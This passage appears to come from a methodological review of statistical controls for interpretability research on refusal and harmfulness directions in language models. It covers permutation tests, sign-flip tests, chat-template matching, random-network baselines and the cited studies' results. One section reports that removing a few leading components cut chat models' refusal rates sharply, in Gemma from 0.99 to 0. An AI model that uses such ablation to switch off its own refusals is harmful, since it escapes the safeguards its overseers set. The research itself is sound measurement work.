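The test statistic must be one that shuffling can change. Accuracy on the training prompts doesn't qualify when there are few prompts, because a probe can then fit any labels perfectly and the p-value is always 1.

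Phipson and Smyth note that the null hypothesis is that the two groups have identical distributions, which is stronger than having equal averages. Suppose 32 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones have the same true average, but their total variances are 4 and 1. With the real labels, the difference in sample means has an expected squared length of 4/32 + 1/320, or 0.128. Shuffling spreads the more variable prompts over both groups and lowers the expected value to about 0.044. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where these lengths may hardly vary, the test would nearly always reject. Groups of equal size avoid the problem because the two expected values are then the same.

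A researcher can rule out some explanations by restricting the shuffle. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied refusal in models that answer questions about images, using a direction built from 5,000 examples labeled as answered or refused. Its control shuffled the labels only within each category, so every category kept its real number of refusals. A direction built from the shuffled labels still reflects any difference in the mix of categories between answered and refused examples. If the real direction has a stronger effect than the shuffled one, the mix of categories can't be the whole explanation.

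### Category labels among harmful prompts

Shuffling categories leaves the harmful prompts unchanged as a group, so the large component that separates all of them from the control set stays the same, and only the differences between categories can change.

Categories with different averages may still need only one direction. Suppose harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0), fraudulent requests at (2, 0, 0) and violent requests at (4, 0, 0). The two harmful categories differ in strength but lie on the same line. To test for a second direction, the researcher should first compute the difference between the averages of all harmful and all harmless prompts, and remove that direction from every harmful activation. The test statistic is the spread of the category averages in the remaining dimensions. The removed direction does not depend on the category labels, so removing it gives the real labels no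 advantage over shuffled ones. However, sampling error in this direction leaves some of the difference in strength behind, so the researcher needs many prompts to estimate it.

A permutation test that shuffles category labels would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis for the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues extracted. When they repeatedly drew prompts from the whole CoCoNot dataset, ignoring its categories, the directions had a mean cosine of 0.956. Shuffled categories should give a similar value, whereas the real categories had cosines of 0.46 to 0.80. But prompts on different subjects would have different average activations even if the model used a single direction to refuse. A rejection would therefore show that several directions are needed to describe the category averages, not that the model uses several directions to refuse.

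### Flipping matched pairs

Some studies match every harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same form. Each pair gives a difference vector $d_i$. The test randomly keeps or swaps the labels within each pair, which multiplies $d_i$ by +1 or −1, and then averages the vectors. If the pairs share a consistent difference, the flipped vectors will partly cancel, and the real average will be longer than the averages after flipping. Otherwise, the lengths will be about the same.

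Flipping the signs of whole rows tests for a consistent contrast, not for rank, because it does not change the singular values. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that flipping requires errors that are independent and symmetric around zero, while ordinary shuffling requires exchangeable errors, meaning that rearranging them does not change their joint distribution.

With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ patterns of signs, but reversing every sign leaves the length of the average unchanged. Five pairs therefore give only 16 distinct lengths and a minimum p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the 5% level.

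### SteerCheck

Sign flips are harder to interpret when the statistic is the effect of steering rather than the length of a vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined this in *STEERCHECK* with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They computed the direction by averaging the differences between activations for paired responses, then used it to steer Qwen3-14B.

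Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and kept it between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not use the sycophancy results to choose the scale.

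One experiment compared the real direction with 960 others, 320 from each of three families. The first family contained random directions in the whole space, and the second contained random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations. The third used the same paired differences as the real direction, but with random signs. On 128 test items, the real direction raised the average score for the less sycophantic answer by 4.23.

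| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effect | At least as strong as the real one | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real one | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set the significance threshold at 1% in advance. An initial run with 100 directions per family could not have reached it, because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 directions per family, the real direction beat the first two families but not the sign-flipped one.

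They also required the direction to work on items where its effect was weak, using the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. The direction failed this test against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. But they had not measured how often this test would detect a real effect, and they treat the result as a failure to establish a specific effect rather than evidence that none exists.

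The sign-flipped family was hard to beat partly because some of its directions were very similar to the real one. Their cosines with the real direction were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, and a quarter were above 0.5. The four directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Within this family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

Beating random directions also does not show that the real direction is special. Across all 960 directions, those with a cosine near zero with the real direction had 29% of its effect on average. The average was 73% at a cosine of 0.3 and 85% at 0.5. Many directions that differ from the real one would therefore pass a comparison with random ones. Steering with the exact opposite of the real direction lowered the score by 3.90, so the effect depends on direction and is not just general disruption. These figures come from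 one behaviour, one layer and one model.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in research on how models explain themselves. Testing random directions with the same covariance as the activations shows whether any typical direction would have the effect. Refitting on shuffled labels shows whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the real labels, and this was the stricter test in that paper.

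None of these comparisons can establish what a direction represents. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the desired response always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the direction may partly reflect those words. They later tested the direction on questions where the user was sometimes right, using two models and two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correct answers when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score for correct answers when the user was right, which looks more like general disagreement than a preference for the truth.

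### Why flipped directions resemble the original

Luo and colleagues derive a number, $A$, that predicts how closely sign-flipped directions will resemble the real one. Let $\bar d$ be the average of the $n$ differences and $u = \bar d/\lVert\bar d\rVert$ the unit vector along it. With random signs $\epsilon_i$, the flipped average is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i$$

Its component along $u$ is the average of the numbers $\epsilon_i (d_i\cdot u)$. The signs are independent and average zero, so this component also averages zero, and its standard deviation is

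$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}$$

The expected squared length of $v$ follows in the same way. The products of different pairs average zero, which leaves only the squared length of each $d_i$. The typical length of $v$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

The cosine between $v$ and $u$ is the component divided by the length. The factors of $1/\sqrt n$ cancel, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

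$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

$A^2$ is the share of the total squared length of the differences that lies along their average. For the sycophancy direction, $A$ was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, $A$ correlated at 0.98 with the standard deviation in simulated flips. That standard deviation was never below 0.44. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models. $A$ approximates the standard deviation less well when some differences are much longer than others.

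Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem, because $n$ cancels, and a strong signal makes it worse. If the pairs consist of independent prompts and the noise is spread over many dimensions, $A^2$ is about $r/(r+2)$, the noise ceiling for a single prompt per class. $A$ is then about 0.22 at $r = 0.1$ and about 0.51 at $r = 0.7$, the value that Joad and colleagues' results imply for harmful refusals in their mixed pool. Sign-flipped versions of a refusal direction would therefore often resemble the original.

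### The length that normalising discards

The extreme case is a set of pairs with exactly the same difference, $d$. Every flipped average is then a multiple of $d$:

$$v = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i\right) d$$

After scaling to length 1, $v$ is either the original direction or its opposite, and $A$ is 1. With 15 pairs, exactly half of the sign patterns give the original direction, and so the same steering effect. The p-value is therefore about 0.5, even though the pairs are perfectly consistent.

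The unscaled length gives the opposite result. The flipped average is as long as the real one only if all 15 signs are the same, which has a probability of 2/32,768, or about 0.00006. With any other pattern of signs, some differences cancel and the average is shorter. Normalising discards the original length, as does scaling every vector to the same KL divergence.

A fair comparison of the steering effects of different directions still requires scaled vectors, but a researcher can use the unscaled length to test whether the pairs have a consistent contrast. Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value remains valid when $A$ is high. However, the comparison then cannot distinguish the real direction from its near neighbours, so they recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with the result.

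A high value of $A$ does not prove that the differences are consistent either. $A$ would also be close to 1 if the differences were all long and lay along one line, but half pointed each way. Their average would then be short, which would show the inconsistency.

If each random flip uses equal numbers of positive and negative signs, any difference that all pairs share cancels exactly. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used eight of each in every block of 16 pairs. A direction for switching from English to French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while one for reducing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. However, the real average gives every pair the same sign, so it is not one of the balanced patterns, and the ranking argument behind the p-value formula no longer strictly applies. None of these results still passed in a check that allowed the odds of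 the two signs to differ slightly.

Scaling can distort other shuffle tests too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the learned feature whose activity differed most between two kinds of text. The largest raw difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 label shuffles. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation made the shuffled labels look stronger than the real ones, because that standard deviation was mostly noise after shuffling.

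### Prompts and tokens that must move together

A shuffle is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, the rearranged data are as likely as the real data. Shuffling prompts one at a time breaks this condition when many prompts share a template. Suppose five templates produce all the harmful prompts and five others produce all the harmless ones. Prompts from the same template have similar activations, whatever their content. Shuffling individual prompts spreads every template over both groups, so the differences between templates nearly cancel. Those differences remain in the real data because each template appears in only one group, so the test can reject the null even if harmfulness has no effect on activations.

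The researcher should shuffle whole templates. There are 252 ways to divide ten templates into two groups of five. Swapping the two groups leaves the length of the difference between them unchanged, so there are 126 distinct values and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three templates per group, the minimum is 0.1, no matter how many prompts each template produces. If every template has both harmful and harmless versions, the researcher can shuffle labels within each template, which is much better. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this principle to data with several levels of grouping by allowing only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations.

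Tokens from one prompt must also move together. In the extreme case where each prompt has ten identical tokens, shuffling tokens individually produces differences in means whose squared length is about a tenth of the real difference's, even if harmful and harmless prompts have the same distribution.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) ran into this problem. It trained neural networks to solve equations for heat, waves and fluids, then tested whether their hidden layers represented physical quantities such as the steepness of a solution. Both these quantities and the networks' activations change gradually over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values across grid points destroyed its smoothness, and every smooth quantity passed the test by more than five standard deviations. Two smooth patterns can correlate by chance far more strongly than a smooth pattern and a scrambled one.

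Patil and colleagues therefore replaced the shuffle with a comparison against other networks, some untrained and some trained on different equations. For the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid, a linear readout explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with less than 8% in 95% of the comparison networks. Neighbouring tokens in a text, like neighbouring grid points, are not independent, so a token-level shuffle can make almost any gradually changing property look significant.

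### Re-estimating everything in each shuffle

If the real analysis used the labels to build a direction, each shuffle must build a new direction from the shuffled labels. For example, *The Granularity Axis* (2026) arranged 75 social roles in five levels, from individuals to large institutions, and built an axis from the contrast between the top two levels and the bottom two. Shuffling the labels 20,000 times while keeping the axis fixed gave strong evidence that the levels followed the expected order, but rebuilding the axis in each shuffle gave weaker evidence. Because there are far more dimensions than roles, an axis built from random labels will also tend to separate the roles used to build it, and the fixed-axis test doesn't account for this. For the same reason, a researcher who searched for the best layer must repeat the search in every shuffle.

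The same applies to any baseline estimated from the data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tries to detect from a model's activations whether the model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method subtracts a baseline, estimated by splitting a set of unseen questions in two, and then shuffles the labels "seen" and "unseen". Each shuffle refits the probe but keeps the baseline fixed.

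Braun tested this on a model whose developers had added randomly chosen test questions to its training data, so that seen and unseen questions were exchangeable by design. One of the four tests was significant (p = 0.0075). Braun then re-estimated the baseline with eight different random splits. In all four tests, the baseline's standard deviation across splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation distribution. Adding this uncertainty to the shuffled values raised the significant test's p-value to 0.0745. That result had already looked doubtful because it came from questions repeated 7 times in training rather than those repeated 50 times.

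A harmfulness study faces the same risk if it subtracts a direction estimated from benign topics, as in the placebo experiment. That direction depends on which topics and prompts the researcher chose. A test that treats the direction as known will understate the uncertainty in what remains after the subtraction.

### Testing for a second and third direction

Shuffling all the labels at once tests whether there is any association. It is not a fair comparison for a second component when the first is real, because the shuffled data still contain the first component's variance.

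Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, solve this problem for a method that finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. For categories of harm, one set could be the activations and the other a column of zeros and ones for each category. The method needs more prompts than variables, so the researcher would first reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components. A sequential test would then work as follows:

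1. Remove the direction that separates all harmful prompts from all harmless ones.
2. Find the combination of the remaining coordinates that correlates best with the categories, and compare its correlation with the best one in each shuffle of the category labels.
3. If the result is significant, remove this component from both sets of variables, and shuffle what is left to test the next one.
4. Stop at the first test that fails. For each component, report the largest p-value so far.

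The shared direction counts as the first, so a rejection in step 2 is evidence for a second direction, and the next rejection is evidence for a third. Taking the largest p-value so far prevents a weaker component from appearing more significant than a stronger one. The procedure needs no further correction for the number of components, because each test runs only if every earlier test rejected its null hypothesis.

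In simulated data with no real association, testing all components against the same shuffles without correction gave at least one false component in 18.3% of datasets. The sequential procedure did so in 4.7%, close to the intended 5%.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against a common way of handling nuisance variables such as prompt length, which is to regress them out of both sets of variables and shuffle the residuals. The fitted effect makes each residual depend on all the other prompts, so the residuals are no longer exchangeable. In one simulation with 15 nuisance variables, this raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 84%. Transforming the residuals into a smaller set of exchangeable values brought it back to about 5%. The error also shrinks as the number of samples grows relative to the number of variables.

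Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used shuffling to choose the dimension of a subspace. They asked models to name objects from descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite", and looked for components shared by many layers. They shuffled the order of the objects separately in each layer, which preserved the covariance within layers but broke the link between different layers' activations for the same object. After 500 shuffles, they kept every component that exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterpart. For Llama-3.1 70B, they kept 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, and five runs with different example prompts agreed to within five dimensions.

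The null hypothesis is that layers have nothing in common beyond chance. Rejecting it is unsurprising when all the layers add to the same residual stream, and a rejection does not show that each of the 1,180 dimensions matters for the task. The count may also be too high, because the shuffled data used to test later components still contains the variance of earlier ones. When overcounting is the main concern, Hong and colleagues suggest comparing every component with the largest shuffled value, which never selects more components than comparing each with its own shuffled counterpart.

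Xu and colleagues compared the 1,180-dimensional subspace selected by their permutation test with subspaces of other sizes. Keeping only the selected subspace preserved nearly all of the model's performance in most layers, and removing it did far more damage than removing a random subspace of the same size. But when they transferred activations from intact prompts to corrupted ones, 2,048 dimensions restored more performance than 1,180, so the test had not found an upper limit on the number of dimensions the model uses. Across six models with 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions, the test selected between 1,180 and 1,537, and the smallest model had the highest count. This suggests that the result depended on the number and variety of objects as well as on the model.

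## How much of the signal comes from wording, formatting or an untrained network?

When all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, shuffling the labels cannot separate harmfulness from wording. A researcher has to change the text, its format or the network itself, and see how much of the result remains. Studies that did this found that much of the apparent structure can appear without any concept of harm, and some of it even in untrained networks.

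### Four ways to subtract a base model from a chat model

Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, which adds markers that show who is speaking and where the reply begins, while base models normally receive plain text. If a researcher subtracts one model's activations from the other's without matching the format, the difference will include the effect of these markers as well as the effect of safety training.

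Nakamura measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. Recording the activation at the last token, with and without the template, allows four subtractions:

1. The chat model with the template minus the base model with plain text.
2. The chat model minus the base model, both with the template.
3. The chat model with the template minus the chat model with plain text.
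4. The template-matched difference for each harmful prompt, minus the average template-matched difference for harmless prompts. Economists call this a difference in differences.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for the response to the template, the wording of the prompt, and refusal. With the template, the base model gives (1, 2, 0) for a harmful prompt and (1, 0, 0) for a harmless one, while the chat model gives (10, 2, 4) and (10, 0, 0). With plain text, the base model gives (0, 2, 0) for the harmful prompt. For the harmful prompt, subtracting the base model's plain-text activation from the chat model's templated one gives the unmatched difference, (10, 0, 4). Using the template for both models gives the matched difference, (9, 0, 4). Both differences mainly reflect the template. The matched difference for the harmless prompt is (9, 0, 0), and subtracting it from the harmful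 prompt's matched difference leaves (0, 0, 4), which contains only refusal.

The real models behaved in much the same way. The table gives effective ranks at the 95% threshold without centring, and the cosine between the first component and the refusal direction, both averaged over layers.

| Subtraction | Effective rank (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) | Cosine (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched formats | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
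| Both models with the template | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Chat model only, template minus plain text | 54, 60, 40 | – |
| Difference in differences | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

Matching the template lowers the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. One likely reason is that the unmatched subtraction compares different tokens. A plain prompt ends in a word or punctuation mark that varies between prompts, while a formatted prompt usually ends in the same marker.

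Most of what the matched ranks of 12 to 17 measure also happens on harmless prompts, so these ranks are not good evidence of a compact safety mechanism. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, a single component accounts for at least 80% of the total, and Nakamura identifies it with the average shift. Harmless prompts alone give matched ranks of 24, 34 and 18. Subtracting the harmless prompts' average shift from the harmful prompts raises the rank to between 41 and 59, and centring, which removes the whole average, raises it to between 76 and 80. The low ranks therefore mainly reflect one large change that chat training makes to any prompt in this format.

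The averages also hide large differences between layers. In three layers of Qwen, the matched rank was 5, 19 and 49. The number of prompts seems to matter less, at least without centring. In one Llama layer, the rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it had almost stopped rising. The centred rank might still grow with more prompts.

Nakamura's contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French, correspond to 31 to 37 components in Llama and Gemma, so low rank is not specific to safety.

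### Why the refusal direction reappears

The difference in differences gives a first component close to the refusal direction, which Nakamura computed as the chat model's difference in means between the same harmful and harmless prompts. Some of this agreement is simple arithmetic. Let $a_h$ and $a_s$ be the chat model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and $b_h$ and $b_s$ those of the base model, all with the template. The average column of the matrix is

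$$(a_h - b_h) - (a_s - b_s) = (a_h - a_s) - (b_h - b_s)$$

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction. If the base model responded identically to both sets of prompts, the average column would equal the refusal direction. A large average column also pulls the first component of an uncentred matrix towards itself. The cosines of 0.50 to 0.86 are therefore not independent evidence for a refusal direction, though they do show that matching the template is not enough to find it.

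In the example, the ordinary refusal direction is (10, 2, 4) − (10, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 4), which still contains the wording coordinate. The base model has the same wording difference, (0, 2, 0), so the difference in differences cancels it. This works only for wording that both models represent the same way. If chat training changed how the model represents questions and requests, that change would remain and could look like a change in safety.

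### Large components and influential ones

Nakamura then removed the leading components of the template-matched matrix from the chat models' activations and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. Removing three components lowered the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0 in Gemma, from 0.96 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.97 to 0.80 in Llama. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left the rate at 0.94 or higher in every model. The leading components matter for refusal, but random directions are a weak baseline because they contain so little of the activations' variation.

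It is less clear what these components do. They come from a shift that harmful and harmless prompts largely share, so removing them may disturb chat behaviour in general. Nakamura detected refusals by searching for 15 stock phrases, so a garbled reply would not count as a refusal. A language model judged 150 of the Llama replies, and Nakamura reports that its verdicts matched the phrase search every time. But Nakamura also describes seven replies that complied despite containing a refusal phrase, which the search should have counted as refusals. A more demanding comparison would remove the leading components of the shift on harmless prompts and check whether refusals fall as far.

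In Llama, the largest components were not always the most influential. The refusal rate was 0.80 after removing three components, 0.92 after five and 0.66 after ten. If each component contributed to refusal in proportion to its singular value, the rate would have fallen steadily. The second component was ineffective, but this is weaker evidence. Removing the third, fourth or fifth on its own lowered the rate only from 0.97 to 0.94, and 100 prompts are too few to rank effects this small. In Qwen, the rate fell steadily, and in Gemma, removing one component was enough.

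A small test network that Nakamura trained gives clearer evidence that rank does not determine behaviour. The network had 128 dimensions and had to follow a simple safety rule. In two versions, a training penalty raised the effective rank to about 40% of those dimensions. One version still followed the rule perfectly after its 80 leading directions were removed, while the other followed it only 10% of the time after its 40 leading directions were removed.

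### Wording that gives the label away

Comparisons within a single model avoid mismatched templates, but harmful and harmless prompts can still differ in form. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested classifiers for malicious prompts on new datasets. One classifier used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish Alpaca prompts from a harmful set called ForbiddenQuestions. It was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from those two sources, but flagged only 15.2% of AdvBench and 7.5% of HarmBench as malicious. When the classifier used activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead, it flagged at most 0.5% of either dataset.

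Random guessing would have done much better, so the classifier must have learned something misleading. It also correctly classified 94.2% of Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset. These results fit a classifier that labels anything unlike ForbiddenQuestions as harmless.

A default of this kind would also complicate the experiment in which GPT-4o turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure. A classifier that calls all unfamiliar text harmless would label the harmless versions correctly regardless of their meaning. Some of these versions may also be nonsense, because GPT-4o was told to use replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

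Other results from the study support the view that wording matters. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, triggered false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. Classifiers using activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. Classifiers performed about equally well on base and chat models, which is hard to explain if they depended on something that safety training added.

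The models themselves can recognise harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The classifiers therefore failed because of what they learned from their training data.

Accuracy can also make a failure look worse than it is, because it depends on a fixed cut-off. Suppose every harmful prompt in a new dataset scores 2 and every harmless one scores 1, but the cut-off is still 3. The classifier would miss every harmful prompt, even though it scores them all above the harmless ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

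In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used this measure with 13 datasets, always testing on a dataset left out of training. The AUROC was about 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the harder datasets, and typically about 0.95 for a newer Qwen model. Probes trained on many datasets can therefore rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well. Fomin had earlier found that the AUROC is 0.08 to 0.16 lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones, so some of the probes' apparent performance is still specific to the training datasets.

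David and Fomin also showed that text with no connection to harm can change the result. They added a short text after each prompt and read the activation at the end of the added text. Telling Llama to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 0.038. Telling it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised the average by 0.036, while an irrelevant fact about the ocean had no effect. On one dataset, an instruction to read the message carefully cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63.

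Gemma-4-12B could appear to have several harmfulness directions or roughly one, depending on whether the prompt ended with a classification instruction. Without the instruction, a direction from some datasets transferred poorly to others, with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding it raised the AUROC to 0.93, and David and Fomin conclude that the instruction had aligned scattered directions with a common axis. Llama and Qwen changed less because their directions already transferred well.

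### What an untrained network can already do

Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 7B from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset labeled by type of harm. With random weights, the directions already separated prompts in all seven harm categories from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. A model starts by giving each token $i$ a vector $e_i$. With random weights, these vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and for simplicity we can give them all length 1. Suppose that later layers do little more than average them, so that a prompt in which token $i$ has frequency $f_i$ has the activation $\sum_i f_i e_i$. If the average frequencies are $p_i$ in harmful prompts and $q_i$ in harmless ones, the difference in means is

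$$\delta \approx \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,e_i$$

and the score of a new prompt $x$ is

$$x\cdot\delta \approx \sum_i f_i\,(p_i - q_i)$$

A linear direction in an untrained network can act as a word-count classifier. If "how" makes up 8% of harmful tokens and 2% of harmless ones, its weight is the difference, +0.06, and each "how" in a new prompt raises that prompt's harmfulness score. This works without training because the network's activations retain enough information about which words are present.

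The same calculation explains why some of the relationships between categories also appear at the start. For two categories A and B with the same harmless prompts,

$$\delta_A\cdot\delta_B \approx \sum_i (p_i^A - q_i)(p_i^B - q_i)$$

so their directions are similar if both use the same words more often than Alpaca does. Violence and financial crime can be close together in an untrained network because people ask about them in similar ways.

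Training changed the geometry, so the final geometry does not come entirely from the random network. The similarity of each category to a general harm direction shifted sharply within about the first 1,000 steps and then stayed fairly stable. The similarities between categories changed most before step 100,000. When chat training began, privacy and hate speech moved closer to the general direction.

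### Rewording and matched prompts

To remove familiar words as a cue, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. The untrained network's AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed close to its original level in violence and privacy, so the rewriting must have left some cue in place. It may even have added one, because the instructions required harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, to match the length and punctuation of the training set.

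A new harmful dataset did not solve the problem either, and some early checkpoints still scored surprisingly well. The scores changed most clearly with prompts from Wang and colleagues, which pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure. The untrained network was near chance on these prompts, with an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace, and the score then rose more or less steadily during training. High early scores returned when the harmless counterparts were reworded, because changing the wording of only one class had given the direction a new shortcut.

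The rising curve on matched prompts is the study's best evidence that Olmo learned something about harm beyond sentence form. But the pairs still differ in the words that make one request harmful, and a trained model might just be better at grouping those words.

By contrast, the AUROC of a truthfulness direction did not start near the maximum and rose during training. The statements in that dataset were about cities, and true and false versions share most of their words, so a word-count classifier would have little to distinguish them by. Maruyama and Pace also suspect that the datasets explain the contrast better than any difference between truth and harm as concepts.

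When they shuffled the labels, the AUROC also varied much more between shuffles at later checkpoints. In a well-trained network, a slight imbalance in a random split can line up with a strong existing direction. A single shuffle could therefore give a high or low score by chance, and a null distribution from an early checkpoint would be too narrow for a late one.

### When directions begin to steer

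AUROC was high from the beginning of training, but the early directions were poor at controlling behaviour. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added each one to the activations of the finished chat model. The earliest directions made its output incoherent, and even after rescaling they did not control refusals reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest but predictable effects, and those from after the start of chat training worked much better.

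Steering towards harm sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, while steering away from it lowered the refusal rate only modestly from its 31% baseline. Harmfulness seems to be one of several causes of refusal. The evaluation included many harmless prompts that the model would have answered anyway, so the refusal rate had less room to fall than to rise.

Olmo may have acquired a concept of harm before step 100,000. The test required every direction to work in the finished model, but training can change which direction represents a concept. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 classified prompts well throughout pretraining but did worse once chat training began, so an early direction might be meaningful in its own network but useless in a later one. With only six checkpoints, the change could also have come well before step 100,000.

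### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested very many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural network research has a similar problem, because many methods for explaining trained networks also produce convincing explanations for networks with random weights.

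The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network, each with new random weights, then computes the p-value with the permutation-test formula, using random networks in place of shuffled labels.

The appendix applies the test to three kinds of information, using 100 random networks for each. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a trivial baseline.

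For geography, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the later layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model did slightly better than the random layers, with a gap of about 25 standard deviations by the end.

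The improvement in prediction was small. It amounted to 25 standard deviations because different random networks gave nearly identical results. A harmfulness study should therefore report the actual difference in AUROC or effective rank as well as its statistical significance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that beating random networks isn't enough, because several explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Suppose that two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since both are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes the two explanations, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation based only on B cannot predict. Likewise, a refusal direction that passes every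 comparison with random networks could be one of several that would have worked.

### Features that look meaningful in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues used to find components that refusal directions share, can also produce convincing results when applied to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature from example texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature.

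In the largest model, the description scores were about as high for random networks as for the trained one. The autoencoders' accuracy in reconstructing activations was often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared. The description scores then fell almost to chance, so the random networks had kept real information about the text.

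Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained model from random networks with a different measurement, which calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, while features in later layers of random networks mostly still responded to one token or a few.

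The method of randomisation also mattered. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia's original starting weights and random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The matched random weights often resembled the trained model more closely. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting weights may therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the model learned.

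### Is a random network the right comparison?

There are two opposing objections to using random weights as a null model. The first is that they are too easy to beat. Training changes almost everything about a network, including how well it separates topics, languages and styles. In Olmo, the spread of activations within each category shrank by several orders of magnitude during training, and harmless prompts showed the same pattern. Tighter clusters are easier to separate whatever they represent, so scoring higher than a random network shows that training improved the separation but doesn't show that the model learned a concept of harm.

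The other objection is that random networks preserve real structure. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists a few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

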